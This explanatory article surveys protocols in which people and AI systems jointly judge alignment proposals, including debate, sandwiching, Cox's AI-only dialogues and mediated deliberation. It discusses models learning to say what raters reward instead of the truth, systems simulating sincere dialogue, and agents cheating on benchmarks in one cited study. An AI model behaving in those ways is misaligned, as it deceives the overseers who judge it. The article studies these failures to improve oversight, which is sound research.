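# How humans and AI systems can jointly evaluate alignment proposals

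## What it means to judge an alignment proposal

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems behave as their developers or users intend. An alignment proposal is a plan for doing that, along with an argument that the plan would work. Proposals range from training recipes of a few lines to programmes for supervising systems more capable than any that exist. AI systems can take part in deciding which proposals deserve trust. A hybrid protocol is a set of rules under which people and AI systems both contribute to the discussion or the verdict.

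Direct evidence on protocols that combine human and AI judgment is scarce. Cox (2026), in *Dialogical Reasoning Across AI Architectures*, had AI systems discuss an alignment proposal without people. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had people deliberate with language models, but about scientific and technological facts. Much of the other evidence comes from related tasks, such as exam questions, and may not apply to alignment proposals.

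A hypothetical proposal illustrates the difficulty. It would train a model to be honest by rewarding answers that human raters mark as honest. Raters would mark the model's answers to many questions, and training would make answers like the well-marked ones more likely. The argument for the proposal is that people can usually tell an honest answer from a dishonest one, so a model that earns good marks will have learned honesty.

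The weak point is that training rewards whatever looks honest to the raters. Suppose two models know the correct answers to 100 questions, and the raters are wrong about 5 of them. The model that states what it believes earns 95 good marks, while the model that states what the raters will accept earns 100. Training therefore favours the second model, and nobody could tell the two apart on the other 95 questions.

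### Testing a plan by running it

Part of the honesty plan is open to experiment. One can train a small model this way and measure how often it lies afterwards. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, ran tests of this kind on a large scale, with training methods that AI agents proposed. The agents, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten failures, among them deception and sycophancy (giving way to a user's stated belief). For each method an agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the result on public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The score for each benchmark was

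(score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline),

so a model that moves from 0.4 to 0.7 on a test with a ceiling of 1 has closed half the gap. The agents never saw one further benchmark for each failure, and on that held-out test the top-ranked method beat the untrained model for all ten failures.

Evaluators don't need a panel to decide whether such a method raised the score, but they do need to guard against cheating. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs and excluded the 2.4% in which they detected cheating, such as training data built to imitate the benchmark. Evaluators also need to consider how far a result generalizes. For deception, the agents worked on a model with 2 billion parameters, and the best method still helped on a model 4.5 times as large. That is good evidence about models of roughly that size, but much weaker evidence about a system whose answers no rater can check.

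In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it. They check "number go up" work by seeing whether a metric improves. "Normal science" also requires interpretation, but experiments and mathematics constrain the answers. People can check what he calls conceptual research only by thinking and arguing about it. The category depends on what people can check at the time of the decision. Einstein's relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it falls outside the conceptual category because experiments and formal methods could test it. Carlsmith puts threat models, overall strategies and much of the early work on supervising advanced AI in the conceptual category.

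The honesty plan spans more than one of these categories. Applied to a small model today, it is close to number-go-up work. But the claim that it would also make a far more capable system honest is conceptual for anyone who must decide now whether to build that system.

### Why there is no answer key

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) call a task "fuzzy" when it lacks clear criteria of success, and "hard to supervise" when people also systematically misjudge the results. They argue that many alignment research tasks have both properties. Researchers cannot safely put an advanced system where it could do serious harm to see what it does, so they measure stand-ins such as honesty tests, and then someone has to judge what the results imply.

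Other sciences can tolerate bad judgement because later results correct it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that a medium called the aether carried light, until experiments and then relativity led them to abandon the idea. But people may discover that they misjudged an alignment proposal only after developers have deployed the system, when it could be too late to correct the mistake.

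Human approval is a poor substitute for the missing answer key. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if developers train AI research agents to win reviewers' approval, the remaining errors will be mostly those that reviewers miss. The honesty plan has the same flaw, except that its errors are in the model's answers rather than in research about the model. Expert opinion doesn't provide a ready standard either, because experts disagree, as Carlsmith notes, about which existing alignment research is good.

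More evidence helps less than it seems to when the pieces share a weakness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of ten studies has a one-in-five chance of wrongly clearing an unsafe system. If their errors are independent, all ten will be wrong about once in ten million cases. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and they would all be wrong if it were, the chance that they fail together is at least 10%. The same applies to judges. Copies of one AI model share training data and weights, and Bowkis and colleagues add that human reviewers share biases too. A mixed panel is attractive to the extent that people and AI systems make different mistakes, which should be measured rather than assumed.

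Measuring how well reviewers judge alignment proposals requires tasks with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest problems that are easy for a specialist and hard for a layperson, or finished research that postdates the AI system's training data. Carlsmith suggests deliberately inserting mistakes into conceptual arguments and checking whether reviewers find them. These tasks are all substitutes for judging a live proposal, and success on them may not transfer.

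### Oversight, debate and other ways to reach a verdict

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems with methods that should keep working once the systems match or exceed their supervisors. Researchers can already study it using a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the three parties involved: non-experts who cannot do a task reliably, a model that has more of the needed skill but is also unreliable, and experts who can do the task reliably. The non-experts work with the model without help from the experts, who only score the result at the end. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) restates the design and uses the gap between what non-experts achieve and what expert supervision would achieve as its measure. For most alignment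 proposals, nobody can confidently fill the expert role.

Debate is the best-known oversight technique, and it is itself an alignment proposal. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game in which two AI agents receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The agents choose their own answers, which may be the same, whereas later experiments, including that of Carro and colleagues, often assign them opposite answers.

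An example from arithmetic shows how a weak judge could supervise two strong debaters, Alice and Bob. Alice states how many prime numbers there are up to about a million (2²⁰) and how many of them are in the lower half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half and gives a count for each part, and Bob again picks a part that is wrong. After 20 steps they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge has done a few sums and one primality test instead of about a million tests.

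Irving and colleagues describe this using complexity theory. A judge limited to polynomial time, which roughly means computations that stay feasible as questions grow, can answer questions in P directly and check proposed answers to questions in NP. With perfect debaters and enough rounds, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in games of limited length. They call this an analogy because real judges are people and real debaters are not perfect.

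In practice, debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". "AI safety via debate" makes this its central claim, but treats whether it holds in any given setting as an empirical question. The paper's own test used images of handwritten digits. Two agents saw the whole image, while the judge, a small image classifier, saw only six pixels. Given random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest agent and a lying agent chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. The liar could choose misleading pixels but could not misreport them, so the judge always had some accurate information.

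It is less clear that a debate about the honesty plan would end in something the judge can check. Suppose Bob argues that raters will sometimes reward falsehoods. The debate might narrow to how often raters err on a certain kind of question, which someone can measure. But it might instead narrow to whether a more capable model would learn to exploit those errors, which the judge would again have to settle by thinking it over. A judge who already trusts human ratings may also side with Alice whatever Bob says. Irving and colleagues call this tendency to rate arguments by prior belief "belief bias", and list a majority vote of several judges among the possible remedies.

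Later theoretical work has fixed part of the debate scheme and exposed other gaps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the original framework assumed an honest debater able to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, and it gives protocols in which a polynomial number is enough. The literature behind *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) also describes the problem of obfuscated arguments, where a false argument can be so long and tangled that the honest debater cannot show where it fails. Judging a serious alignment proposal usually requires combining many uncertain, correlated findings into one estimate of risk, and Bowkis and colleagues doubt that current protocols can do this.

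Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for a single answer, right or wrong, while the judge asks it questions. If judges do as well under consultancy as under debate, the opposing debater has not helped them.

Debate and consultancy govern what a judge hears. A panel of several judges also needs a rule for combining their views. In deliberation, the judges exchange reasons before giving final verdicts, and the rules may require them to agree. In voting, they give verdicts without discussion and the majority wins. Weighted voting weights each vote by the judge's stated confidence. If one judge rejects the honesty plan with confidence 90 and two accept it with confidence 40 each, a simple majority accepts it, but a weighted vote rejects it by 90 to 80.

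### Better than what?

Whether the hybrid does better can depend on which of four baselines it is compared with: the AI systems alone, the people alone, the better of those two, or the same people and AI systems voting without discussion. The invented figures below show the percentage of correct verdicts on a set of proposals already known to be sound or unsound.

| Invented case | People alone | AI alone | People and AI vote | Hybrid with discussion |
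|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 75 | 76 | 70 |
| B | 68 | 70 | 78 | 75 |
| C | 80 | 60 | 68 | 74 |

In case A the hybrid scores 10 points higher than people alone, but lower than the AI systems alone. In case B it does better than either, but a vote would have scored 3 points higher without the time spent on discussion. In case C the discussion beats the vote by 6 points, but the right decision is still to leave the AI systems out.

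The right baseline for joint review depends on what a laboratory would otherwise do. A laboratory that already relies on human review will want to compare joint review with people alone, while one about to automate its review should compare it with AI alone. Comparing joint review with the better of the two shows whether combining them is worthwhile, and comparing it with a vote shows what the exchange of reasons adds.

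Bowman and colleagues had participants answer exam questions and timed reading-comprehension questions with the help of a chat model that often made mistakes. Assisted participants scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. To learn whether the conversation caused the improvement, one would also have to compare these scores with the result of combining the unaided human answers and the model's answers by a fixed rule. Each task had only five participants, and the results exclude one person from each group who did better unaided than the model. This exclusion fits the sandwiching design, which requires participants weaker than the model, but it means the results provide little evidence about teams with a strong human member. The questions also had known answers, which live alignment proposals lack.

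An accuracy of 70% measured on 100 proposals has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so most of the differences in the table could be due to chance. Picking the better party after seeing the scores also slightly overstates that party's accuracy, because the higher of two noisy scores tends to be too high. Chen and colleagues give the same caution about their best training method, which they chose from roughly 150.

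Accuracy also counts approving a flawed plan and rejecting a sound one as equal mistakes. If 70 of the 100 proposals are flawed, a judge who rejects them all without reading any of them scores 70%, the same as the hybrid in case A. For a plan meant to control a dangerous system, a wrong approval is usually much worse than a wrong rejection, so any comparison should also report how many flawed plans were approved.

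## AI systems discussing a proposal without people

There is very little evidence on how well AI systems review alignment proposals by themselves. Cox's experiment, published in January 2026, appears to be the only one so far in which AI systems discussed an alignment proposal at length. It is a useful model of how to run such a discussion, but it does not show how good the resulting judgments are, because Cox did not score them and nobody knows whether the proposal would work.

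### The proposal under discussion

Cox, who teaches philosophy and peace studies at College of the Atlantic in Maine, tested a proposal of his own. His approach to AI draws on research into negotiation and conflict resolution. In his 2023 book *Smarter planet or wiser earth?*, he argues that AI is moving beyond "monological" inference, which applies algorithms of symbolic logic. He thinks it may become capable of "dialogical" reasoning, the kind people use when they negotiate or solve problems as a group.

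Viral Collaborative Wisdom (VCW) applies this idea to alignment. Cox wants developers to treat alignment as a relationship they build with AI systems rather than a problem of control. People and AI systems would look for the interests behind each other's stated positions, as negotiators do, and discover shared values by trying them out. For the second step, Cox draws on satyagraha, Gandhi's method of nonviolent struggle, which he treats as a form of experiment. "Viral" refers to how he expects the practice to spread. Cox also argues that an AI system has a self-interested reason to keep human communities flourishing, because it may need them as a source of data for revising its own training.

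### How the dialogues ran

Cox gave the AI systems four roles. A proposer defended VCW and a responder criticised it. A monitor assessed the quality of the exchange without taking a side, and a translator summarised it in plain language. In six dialogues, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o each defended VCW once against each of the other two. Claude was the monitor in all six.

All participants received the same 4,963-word briefing, which explained VCW, criticised existing approaches to alignment and answered common objections. The responder had therefore seen some objections, along with Cox's replies, before it wrote anything. Comparing its criticisms with the objections in the briefing would show how many were new.

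Each dialogue lasted six turns, and each side wrote one message per turn. In turns 1 and 2 the proposer set out the framework and the responder raised its basic objections. In turns 3 to 5 Cox prompted the proposer to go deeper into VCW's mechanisms and the responder to challenge them harder. In turn 6 the proposer looked for common ground and possible changes to VCW, and the responder set out where the two agreed and which cruxes remained, meaning the premises or steps their disagreement depended on. Cox also told responders, "Do not sacrifice intellectual honesty for the appearance of consensus."

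The six dialogues produced 72 messages and 576,822 characters, or about 8,000 characters per message.

| Proposer | Responder | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Gemini | 105,251 |
| Claude | GPT-4o | 119,504 |
| Gemini | Claude | 91,471 |
| Gemini | GPT-4o | 102,636 |
| GPT-4o | Claude | 76,513 |
| GPT-4o | Gemini | 81,447 |

### Whether different models found different problems

Cox found that the models tended to raise different objections. Claude's centered on verification, or how to tell a system that engages in dialogue sincerely from one that only simulates it. Gemini's centered on bias and the difficulty of carrying out VCW on a large scale, and GPT-4o's on practical barriers to implementation. Cox concludes that researchers should test a proposal with several model families.

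That is sensible advice, but six dialogues are weak evidence for it, and each model was the responder in only two. If the three models were identical, and each had a 50% chance of raising a given objection in each dialogue where it was the responder, one model would still raise it in more dialogues than either of the others about 52% of the time. Someone reading the transcripts could easily mistake that difference for a speciality.

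The models' apparent specialities also overlap. Cox lists verification, scalability and the perpetuation of bias as objections that came up across several dialogues and responders. He also associates these concerns with Claude and Gemini in particular, so the models may have differed more in emphasis than in what they noticed. Cox proposes running the dialogue with Claude on both sides as a control. If two copies of Claude raise as wide a range of objections as Claude and Gemini do, the variety comes from asking twice rather than from using different models.

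Even a real difference in objections would not show that the models make different mistakes. Three responders could each raise a different, reasonable concern and all miss the flaw that would make the plan fail. Cox did not plant a known error in the briefing, and no outside expert checked the criticisms, so it is unknown what share of VCW's serious problems the responders found.

Cox reports that the dialogues dealt much more with VCW's procedures than with its claims about the nature of AI systems, including the argument from self-interest. This is a clear omission because that argument matters a great deal to the plan. If a capable system could get the data it needs without flourishing human communities, it would lose the reason VCW gives it to protect them.

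Cox suggests that the prompts might explain the omission, or that the models' training might make them reluctant to describe themselves. The prompts seem a less likely explanation, because the briefing had a part on the self-interest argument and the responders had instructions to think carefully about AI interests and values.

### Longer messages and new ideas

Messages were 42% longer in the middle phase than in the early one, and Cox takes this as a sign that the discussion deepened. But he prompted the models for more depth in the middle phase, and a model can comply by writing more. Length also varied for reasons that have little to do with depth. The dialogue in which Claude defended VCW against GPT-4o was 56% longer than the one in which the two models swapped roles.

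A better measure would follow individual objections. For the verification objection, one could check whether the proposer answered it, whether the responder's next message took account of the answer, and whether the disagreement narrowed to something people could test. The participants in a deep discussion might identify a specific situation in which a sincere system and a simulating one would behave differently, rather than repeat at greater length that sincerity is hard to verify.

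Another reason for caution comes from *Talking Past the Machine* (2026), which examined politeness and other signals of cooperation, turn by turn, in nearly 27,000 conversations between people and AI systems. The AI systems could produce these signals while the person did the work of cooperating. Two AI systems could presumably exchange the same signals without either doing that work, although the study did not test this.

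Cox's experiment also has no comparison without dialogue. *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (2026) includes one, though for a very different task. It tested whether AI agents' beliefs about an environment overlapped more when they talked while exploring it than when they explored in silence. Talking reduced the overlap in all three dialogue conditions, by 0.05 to 0.15 on the study's scale, because the agents hallucinated 60–69% of the things they mentioned. When the researchers excluded those mentions, talking increased the overlap by 0.06 to 0.19. For VCW, the equivalent would be to have Claude and Gemini each write a critique alone, then check whether their dialogue produced any sound objection that both critiques lacked.

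Such a comparison would also test Cox's best example of a new idea emerging from dialogue. In the final turn of an exchange with GPT-4o, Claude suggested that VCW might work as a "transitional framework", useful for current and near-term AI but not a solution for superintelligence. Cox says neither side started from this position. But it is a natural compromise to suggest for almost any alignment proposal, and Claude might have offered it in a review written alone. An appendix also lists the transitional framing among the ideas that emerged when Cox and Claude worked on the paper together. It is therefore unclear how much the experimental dialogue contributed to the idea.

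### Whether the responders gave in too easily

If AI systems are sycophantic towards each other as well as towards users, they could reach a consensus for bad reasons. Cox reports no evidence of premature convergence and quotes Claude, which wrote in turn 5 of its dialogue with Gemini that it remained "deeply skeptical" that VCW could meet its main objections. But when Gemini was the responder to Claude, it ended by praising a "tour-de-force defense" and saying it was "now convinced that VCW represents a significant advance".

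Cox presents Gemini's statement as a sign of genuine dialogue, in which positions change. It may be one, but a model that had given way to a long and confident argument could have written the same sentence. Cox also says that every responder kept up substantive criticism to the end, which is compatible with Gemini changing its position if it still had reservations. Claude's scepticism is hard to interpret too, because Claude was instructed to be sceptical. Some movement towards agreement in turn 6 is also unsurprising, since both sides were prompted to look for it.

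One way to tell whether a model was persuaded or just gave in is to vary the quality of the defence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Gemini gives VCW a 30% chance of working before the discussion and 70% after reading Claude's defence. If a defence with a planted error raises the figure from 30% to 65%, nearly all of the change happens whether or not the argument is sound.

For questions with known answers, researchers can run a simpler test. In *Not Just RLHF* (2026), a model reads a question and three other models' arguments for the same wrong answer, then gives its own answer. Some versions name the other models, some keep them anonymous, and one makes their answers look like the model's own earlier output. Researchers could use this design on a single checkable claim within an alignment proposal, though not on VCW as a whole. Carro and colleagues also used questions with known answers,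 so they could tell whether AI judges had moved towards the truth.

Responders agreed that stakeholder involvement and transparency are valuable under any framework, that behaviour is easier to assess than internal states, and that VCW may be more useful in the near term than for superintelligence. The point about behaviour conflicts with the verification objection. If a system can simulate sincere dialogue, its behaviour would mislead an evaluator, just as well-marked answers mislead the raters in the honesty plan. Several responders also suggested combining VCW with other methods such as formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification, but this suggestion isn't much help until someone says what the specification would be.

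### The drifting name

In Cox's pilot dialogues, the models kept getting the proposal's name wrong. They wrote "Cooperative" 90 times and the correct word, "Collaborative", only 3 times, and they sometimes changed "Viral" to "Voluntary". Cox then added a note to every prompt that gave the exact name and explained the choice of words. In the main experiment, the models used the correct word 90 times and the wrong one 3 times. Such an exact reversal is odd enough to be worth checking against the transcripts.

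Cox suggests that the models may have drifted towards a more familiar phrase, since cooperative AI is an established research field. A model reviewing a proposal could similarly mistake an unusual plan for a familiar one and criticise the wrong plan. Cox meant "Collaborative" to convey genuine dialogue as opposed to strategic coordination. Using the corrected name doesn't rule out the mistake, because a model can use the right word without distinguishing between the two ideas.

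Cox also treats the episode as support for VCW, since it illustrates his view that people and AI systems must preserve shared meanings through continued dialogue. But he corrected the drift with an instruction he wrote before the main dialogues began, which looks more like control than dialogue.

Cox also makes the broader claim that the experiment provides evidence for VCW, the framework it tests. The transcripts show that AI systems can conduct the style of dialogue VCW calls for when a prompt assigns them roles in one. But VCW also depends on AI systems reasoning this way when their goals differ from people's and they could gain by pretending. The experiment didn't test this, because its participants had nothing at stake.

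### Claude's part in the assessment

Claude argued in four of the six dialogues and was the monitor in all six, so it assessed exchanges that included its own arguments. This is a problem if models favour their own output. Three instances of Claude agreed when they assessed the same excerpt, which shows that Claude's assessment of it was consistent. But if Claude overrates long, courteous exchanges, all three instances will probably overrate them.

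Claude also wrote the code that ran the dialogues, structured the experimental conditions, processed the transcripts, calculated the statistics, picked out representative quotations and produced first drafts of the paper. As responder, Claude wrote every passage that Cox quotes to show that a new position emerged, that honest disagreement survived and that responders resisted false consensus. Claude may have been the best critic of the three, but its help in choosing the quotations may also have affected the selection.

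Readers can see this problem only because Cox describes the collaboration in an appendix. To reduce it, people who did not know which model wrote each message could code the objections, which would remove Claude from the assessment of its own work. Hiding the names would not be a complete safeguard, since models have recognisable styles.

### What the person contributed

Although only AI systems took part in the dialogues, Cox devised VCW, decided to test it this way, framed the research questions and made the final judgments about what went into the paper. He calls his work with Claude a genuine collaboration but accepts sole responsibility for the paper's claims.

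Cox's account includes one instance in which a person seems to have improved the review. He lists among his own contributions noticing that several AI systems had neglected VCW's basic claims about AI systems in their dialogues. This is a single anecdote, and Cox had an unusual advantage because he wrote the proposal and knew what it depended on. He described the gap after the experiment ended, but someone who noticed it after turn 2 could have asked the responder about it in turn 3.

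Cox suggests that people could serve as monitor or translator in a hybrid version. The monitor seems better placed to catch an omission of this kind, if the rules let them intervene during the dialogue. A translator who only summarises the finished exchange would have to leave the gap for another round. The choice of person would also matter, because if Cox monitored a discussion of VCW, he would be assessing criticism of his own plan.

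### Follow-ups and the missing score

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the experiment, or a follow-up with human participants, by October 2026. The most similar work is a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *an experiment in human ai co evolution a proposed framework*. Its author relayed messages among five AI systems (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.0, GPT-5.2, Grok and DeepSeek), which drafted a framework for alignment and human collective intelligence. Under this framework, AI systems could make suggestions, but only human deliberative bodies could make decisions.

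The five systems wrote a proposal rather than evaluating one, so the exercise doesn't test Cox's findings. But it shows how hard it can be to separate the human's contribution from the AI systems'. The author relayed and synthesised the messages, and could have influenced the outcome through what each system read. The author concedes that the protocol depends heavily on how well the human facilitates, that nobody has tested the framework in practice, and that AI systems writing about AI governance have a conflict of interest.

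Cox says that he tested only one proposal, with three model families from Western companies, and that six turns may be too few to reach a stable conclusion. Human experts have not yet assessed the quality of the dialogues. Besides the same-model control, he proposes dialogues of 15 to 25 turns, models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, and direct questions about claims the participants neglected. He would also test other proposals, including Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so repeating the experiment with current models would be worthwhile even without these changes.

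Those steps would improve the evidence about AI-only dialogue, but they would not produce a baseline score to compare a hybrid protocol against. To get one, researchers could write two versions of each of 50 short proposals, one with a planted flaw. Claude and Gemini would rate every version before and after discussing it, without being told which versions were flawed. Their ratings before the discussion would show how well each detects the flaws alone, and the change afterwards would show what the dialogue adds. The researchers could then repeat the exercise with a human monitor to measure what the person adds.

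## Which roles people and AI systems take

Cox gave his participants four roles, but a full review of an alignment proposal involves at least seven: writing the proposal, supplying facts, criticising, moderating, summarising, judging and ratifying. Ratifying means formally accepting the verdict and answering for it. A protocol can give any of these roles to a person, an AI system or both, so readers can infer little about what people can influence just from knowing that they take part.

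### What changes when an AI system takes a job

AI systems can draft a proposal, or list thirty objections to one, in minutes, much faster than people can, and their training covers more published research than any person could read. People are more likely to know things that nobody has published, such as why a laboratory abandoned a similar proposal last year. How independent a reviewer is from the author depends on the pair, because copies of one model share blind spots and close colleagues can too. The author also has to answer for the proposal. A person can still defend or withdraw it a year later, but if a model wrote it, the developer may have retired that model by then.

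Both people and AI systems can supply facts for an evaluation. An AI system can search a thousand pages of test results quickly, but it may invent a result. A person is slower, but can often get unpublished results by asking the team that has them.

Whoever summarises a proposal decides what the other evaluators see of it. Komo's *Council Session 18* (2026) is a small, informal example. The organisers asked 28 models to criticise the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, but gave them only a 500-word summary of the 29,000-word document. They later voided the session because the summary had shaped the criticism, and a session with the full text reached substantially different conclusions. The models themselves made that diagnosis, so it is weak evidence, but it is plausible because the summary left out 98% of the words.

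A moderator decides which question comes next and when to stop. In an exchange as long as Cox's, a model can track every unanswered objection, a task that would exhaust most people. A person may be better at noticing a neglected issue, as Cox did after his dialogues.

An AI judge can read every transcript and explain its verdict within minutes, but if one model judges a hundred proposals, it may make the same mistake a hundred times. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) cites research on mental-health advice, drawing on 2,000 expert evaluations, in which AI judges consistently overrated models' answers and overlooked safety problems. Advice to patients is very different from alignment research, but both errors would be serious in an alignment review. Human judges get tired and may not follow a technical argument, but a group of them is less likely to make the same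 mistake every time.

Accountability matters most in ratification. A judge says whether the plan would work, while a ratifier decides whether the organisation will rely on that verdict. There is a strong case for having people ratify, because an AI system can't lose its job or its reputation over a bad decision. But a person with ten minutes for a 60-page review can do little more than approve the summary, which leaves them accountable for a decision that nobody has really checked.

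### People judging alongside or above AI systems

In debate, as Irving and colleagues describe it, AI systems supply the facts and criticism, and the person only judges. But with a single judge, nobody else can correct a mistaken verdict.

Another design puts the person on a panel with AI judges. All the panel members receive the same material, either the proposal and evidence or the transcript of a debate about the proposal, and each gives a verdict before and after deliberating. The panel combines the final verdicts by a rule it chose in advance. Carro and colleagues tested a version of this on factual claims.

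Here is how such a panel might review the honesty plan, using invented judges, test results and probabilities. A person, Dana, and two AI judges from different developers, Model A and Model B, have to decide whether the plan would make a much more capable model honest enough to deploy. The plan's author has attached a test in which training cut the share of a small model's answers that the raters marked as dishonest from 12% to 3%.

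Each judge first privately estimates the probability that the plan will work and writes it down. Dana puts it at 65% and Model A at 70%, both because of the test. Model B puts it at 30%.

In round one, Model B points out that the same raters marked the answers in both training and the test, so a model that had learned to say whatever raters accept could also have scored 3%. Model A replies that this is possible but that nothing in the test shows it happened.

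In round two, Dana asks whether any test questions have answers established independently of the raters. The briefing doesn't include this information, so she asks the author, who sends results for 400 such questions. The raters were wrong about 20 of them. The small model answered 16 of those 20 correctly before training but only 4 afterwards.

In round three, Model A argues that 20 questions are too few to justify rejecting the plan, and that better raters would make fewer mistakes. Model B answers that developers couldn't tell whether raters had improved on questions that only the more capable model can answer. The panel has found a crux, which is whether anyone can keep the raters' mistakes rare on such questions. The judges then give their final probabilities, again in private.

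| Judge (invented) | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | 65% | 20% |
| Model A | 70% | 40% |
| Model B | 30% | 15% |

If a probability above 50% counts as a vote to accept, the panel would have voted two to one to accept the plan before the discussion and unanimously to reject it afterwards. Dana changed the outcome by finding a fact that neither model had. She found it because she could question the author, and a model with the same access might have found it too.

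Under the same procedure, a confident but mistaken Model B could have talked Dana out of a correct verdict, in a transcript that looked just as thoughtful. The two models can outvote Dana under majority rule. A laboratory that wants a person to be accountable for the decision has to add a rule that gives that person control over it, such as a human veto.

### A person carrying messages between models

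*The Symbiotic Co-Evolution Framework* (Robin, 2026) describes the protocol behind the forum post *An experiment in human AI co-evolution*. Beth Robin, the moderator, sent prompts to all five AI systems at once, collected their replies, and sent each system a combined summary. She repeated this until the systems converged, after five rounds.

The models began by selecting problems from a list. Gemini and GPT-5.2 selected human collective intelligence, while Claude and Grok selected alignment and human wellbeing. In round two DeepSeek, the facilitator, merged the two problems into one. Each model then proposed a component of a solution, and in round four they worked out how the components fitted together. In the last round they drafted the text, with Claude, Gemini, GPT-5.2 and Grok each leading on one layer of a governance framework.

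It is unclear who controlled the summaries between rounds, because Robin attributes them to the moderator in one passage and to DeepSeek in another. The white paper also says the moderator intervened in the substance only where the process needed coordination. Publishing the raw replies next to each summary would let a second person check that claim.

Robin suggests that the models agreed quickly because they had no egos or status to protect. Another explanation is that the merged problem gave both camps what they had asked for, so neither had to give anything up. Reviewers of an alignment proposal have less room for this kind of compromise, because they can't merge "this plan would work" with "this plan would fail".

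The exercise is one author's unvalidated trial. Robin acknowledges that other models, another moderator or a different procedure might have produced substantially different results. A laboratory could adapt the protocol to review the honesty plan by sending it to five models separately and then circulating their objections, but the trial does not show how accurate the result would be.

### An AI mediator among people

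The design with the most data reverses these roles, with people holding the opinions and an AI system conveying them. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built such a system, the Habermas Machine, and tested it with 5,734 participants in the UK, mostly on political questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

Participants worked in groups of about five, and each privately wrote a short opinion. One language model turned these opinions into many candidate group statements (32 in an example from *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*). A second model predicted how each participant would rank the candidates, and the system combined the predictions as in a ranked-choice election. Participants then ranked the leading statements themselves and wrote private critiques of the winner. The system used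 the critiques to write revised statements, and the group voted again.

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. The mediators received training and a bonus for each statement the group preferred, but they weren't professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The machine wrote a statement in seconds, while the mediators took several minutes. Its statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' averaged 105, but participants still endorsed the machine's more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

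The critique stage is most relevant to alignment reviews. In three cohorts, participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one in 64% to 68% of comparisons. They might have liked a statement more just because they had worked on it, so Tessler and colleagues ran a further experiment with 245 people. All of them wrote critiques, but only some of the revised statements took the critiques into account, and the groups ranked these higher. Critiques also gave dissenters more influence. Minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements, which matched the average size of the minority, and 0.36 in the revised ones.

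The researchers also measured agreement as the percentage-point gap between a group's majority and minority on an issue. A group that splits 3–2 scores 20 points, and one that splits 4–1 scores 60. Agreement rose by about 8 points after mediation but did not change in groups that only read and rated one another's opinions.

This measure doesn't show whether a group has moved towards the truth. Suppose five reviewers of the honesty plan start out three to two in favour and finish four to one in favour. Their agreement has risen by 40 points, but if the plan is flawed, one more of them is now wrong. The measure makes sense for political questions, where people may disagree because they want different things, but people reviewing a proposal also need to find out who is right.

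The machine doesn't check facts either, and Tessler and colleagues warn that ill-informed opinions may lead to ill-informed statements. They ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population, but left out the usual fact-finding and expert testimony. Opinions still shifted, with support for reducing the number of people in prison rising from 60% to 75%. In an alignment review, someone would have to supply and check the evidence. The machine might be more useful for drafting a statement of what the reviewers disagree about than for drafting their verdict.

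### People ratifying what AI systems draft

Zaghouani proposes a three-layer design to address criticisms of the Habermas Machine, including that participants can't see whose views shaped which phrases. Zaghouani reports no results from building it.

In the first layer, participants submit opinions, evidence and critiques, and an AI system sorts them into clusters of similar contributions. It shows people this map before it drafts anything. To check whether one view dominates, it calculates the entropy

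H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of contributions in cluster k. Entropy is highest when all the clusters are the same size.

The second layer drafts group statements. Each draft has to represent the main clusters, include at least one minority critique and name the conflicts that remain. The system then picks the draft with the highest value of

α · Endorsement + β · Coverage + γ · Diversity − δ · Erasure.

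Coverage measures how closely the draft matches something in each cluster. Diversity does the same for minority clusters, and Erasure is a penalty for leaving out important critiques. Participants' representatives and facilitators agree in advance on how far anyone may adjust the four weights.

The system also records which contributions each clause came from. To identify them, it compares the wording, then generates the clause again with a contribution removed. If the clause changes, that contribution probably influenced it. In an alignment review, if a draft included the claim that human raters are reliable enough for the honesty plan, reviewers could trace the claim to its sources and might discover that those sources all relied on a single test.

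Only people act as ratifiers in the third layer. Each participant can normally challenge three clauses per round, and the system offers alternative wordings. Facilitators can veto a draft if they record their reasons, and 20% of active participants can force a reconsideration. A random subset of participants reviews the statement, and then the whole group votes on the revised version.

Zaghouani illustrates this with 200 people discussing urban transport, 12 of whom want better disability access. The draft mentions "inclusive design" but not wheelchair-accessible vehicles. Its similarity score for this group is 0.52, below the system's 0.7 threshold for flagging a group as under-represented. A member of the group challenges the clause and chooses one of three new wordings.

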